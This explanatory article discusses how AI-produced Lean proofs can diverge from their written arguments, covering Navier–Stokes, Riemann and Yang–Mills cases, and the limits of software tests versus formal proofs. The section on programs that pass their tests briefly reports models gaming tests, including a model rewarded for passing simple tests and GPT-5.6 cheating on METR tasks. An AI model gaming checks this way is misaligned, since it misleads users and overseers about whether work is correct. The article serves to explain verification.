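paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅,

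where *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it needs a bound on one more derivative. Both arguments split *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a point on a two-dimensional grid. Each extra derivative makes the high-frequency waves smaller by one more power of |*k*|, and solving the equation costs one power. Four extra derivatives therefore leave waves that shrink like 1/|*k*|³, and their sum over the grid is finite, because any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses a sum of fourth powers, so it needs the fifth derivative.

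The other mismatch is in a bound on the pressure that helps show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between the two flows, while the code's depends on two, and the derivations use different methods.

The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy, which OpenAI has confirmed, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports the company's explanation that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but his team takes no position on whether the paper's argument is right.

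The four-derivative bound may well be sound, since third powers are enough for the sum. But someone who used the paper's bound in her own work would be relying on a claim that the cited Lean code does not prove.

### How a wrong explanation can accompany a valid proof

Bastounis and colleagues show with a school-level example that a mismatch can also hide a real mistake. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a false proof of it. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0, the expression equals 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

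This happens because a model translating a written argument into Lean revises its code until Lean accepts it, and acceptance depends only on whether the code proves the formal statement. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Translating the finished code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to check that translation too.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. The problem is phrases such as "the smallest number for which this equation has no solution", which may not refer to anything. Because the result covers all possible texts, it leaves open whether models could learn to translate most papers people actually write.

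Some written proofs by OpenAI's models contain errors. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on. It also revised another fourteen, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI had therefore withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%, within days, before specialists could have read most of them. The Indian Express reports that about 42% of the remaining main results had a Lean version. Readers had only the written argument for the rest.

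### When the statement is the difficult part

The official Navier–Stokes problem offers four statements to prove, and OpenAI's model proved the two that allow an external force to act on the fluid. Most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians then proved that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the prize problem is settled but that the most important question about the equations remains open. The official wording of 2000 already differed from what people meant by it, and a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved that difference.

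A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis caused less trouble of this sort. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, and published about 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, a person reading eight hours a day for 250 days a year would need more than 23 years to read them all. According to Hindustan Times, the organisation that develops Lean reported on 21 November that it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

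The hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: every zero of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians have known exactly what it means for more than a century, so people could check the formal statement carefully even though nobody could read the proof. Alpöge offered no conventional written proof, so nobody could mistake the certificate for a check on one. But the ideas in the proof are hard to extract, and mathematicians wanted a proof partly for the techniques it would bring.

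Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, was much harder to state. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, which is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof while they examined the result.

The committee's five experts spent their time on the part that Lean cannot check. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the code with the informal treatment. A week later they said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean. They accepted the theorem but could not vouch for the written proof, which they withheld and did "not claim to fully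 understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak because it did not establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. So they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They said the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They released the remaining material on 25 November, after criticism of the delay, and marked each item as unassessed.

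Their verdict has not ended the argument. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes "weak-existence", which roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without showing that the limit has the properties it should. The critic thinks OpenAI's model proved exactly that. In Mint, Edward Witten, who helped write the description, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but does not address this objection. Running the kernel again could not settle the matter, because the critic and Witten may agree about every line of the code and still disagree about what the problem asked for.

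A newcomer would have even less chance of settling it, but she could ask a specialist a narrow question, such as "Does this formal statement require the limit to have the properties the problem lists?" That question is much easier to answer than whether 1,147 pages are correct.

### Programs that pass their tests

Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended, and that use is becoming more practical. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalising OpenAI's paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, compared with the 17 hours it took with AI. The comparison is loose, since the first figure counts human labour and the second counts elapsed time on a large amount of computing power. Still, Cook now has models write formal proofs to check his work for a blog post, and suggests the same method could show that a set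 of security policies is consistent.

Most programs are checked only with tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, so a pass shows only that the program is right for that input. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests on 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2026, and it will be right every year until 2100, which is not a leap year.

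Adding tests helps only if one of them covers the faulty case, and trying every case is rarely possible. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 585 years.

Faults that depend on timing are even harder to catch with tests. The booking program loses a sale only when both copies read the number of seats before either writes it back. Suppose two test purchases overlap in this way once in 50 attempts. A single attempt would then miss the fault 98% of the time, and 100 attempts would still miss it about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A better test would add a pause between the reading and the writing, so that the two purchases are sure to overlap, but the engineer would think of this only if she already suspected the fault.

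AI-written code sometimes passes tests but is still wrong, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for passing only the simplest tests. GPT-5.6 cheated on METR's software tasks, which would have looked like ability if the evaluator had not noticed.

A model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If it treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may well write a test that wrongly expects 2100 to be one, and the program will pass. Tests are better evidence when the expected answers come from another source, such as a published standard, past records or an older, trusted program.

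A formal proof covers every input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. Suppose the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. To rule that program out, someone has to add the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

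The engineer could run into the same problem with a proof about her booking program. She might have a model prove that the number of seats left always equals the starting number minus the number sold. The proof would need a formal description of how the database handles simultaneous purchases. If the model described PostgreSQL's behavior, the proof checker would accept a valid proof, but her MySQL database would still lose updates. She would learn more from running two overlapping purchases on a test copy than from the proof, because the test uses the real database.

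### Subjects without a checker

The proof checker Lean could confirm the rule the language teacher needed, that variances add for independent quantities, but it could not check whether her pupils' two scores are independent, because that depends on the pupils. Most explanations outside mathematics rest on such facts about the world, and checking them requires an observation whose result the model's text cannot influence.

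A biologist can try an unfamiliar method on a sample whose contents she already knows, and on another that should give no result. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous when a photograph and a persuasive explanation cannot. Theoretical physicists often have no experiment to turn to, so they test a new formula against results they already trust, as Schwartz did with Claude's calculation. These checks are slower than running a kernel and seldom as conclusive; a method that works on one known sample, for example, may fail on the next.

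Tests cannot settle some questions before someone has to decide. A business owner who asks an AI model which of two databases will suit her growing company in five years must choose before she can find out. She can still ask people who have run both, and she can choose the one that would be easier to replace, so that less depends on the model's answer being right.
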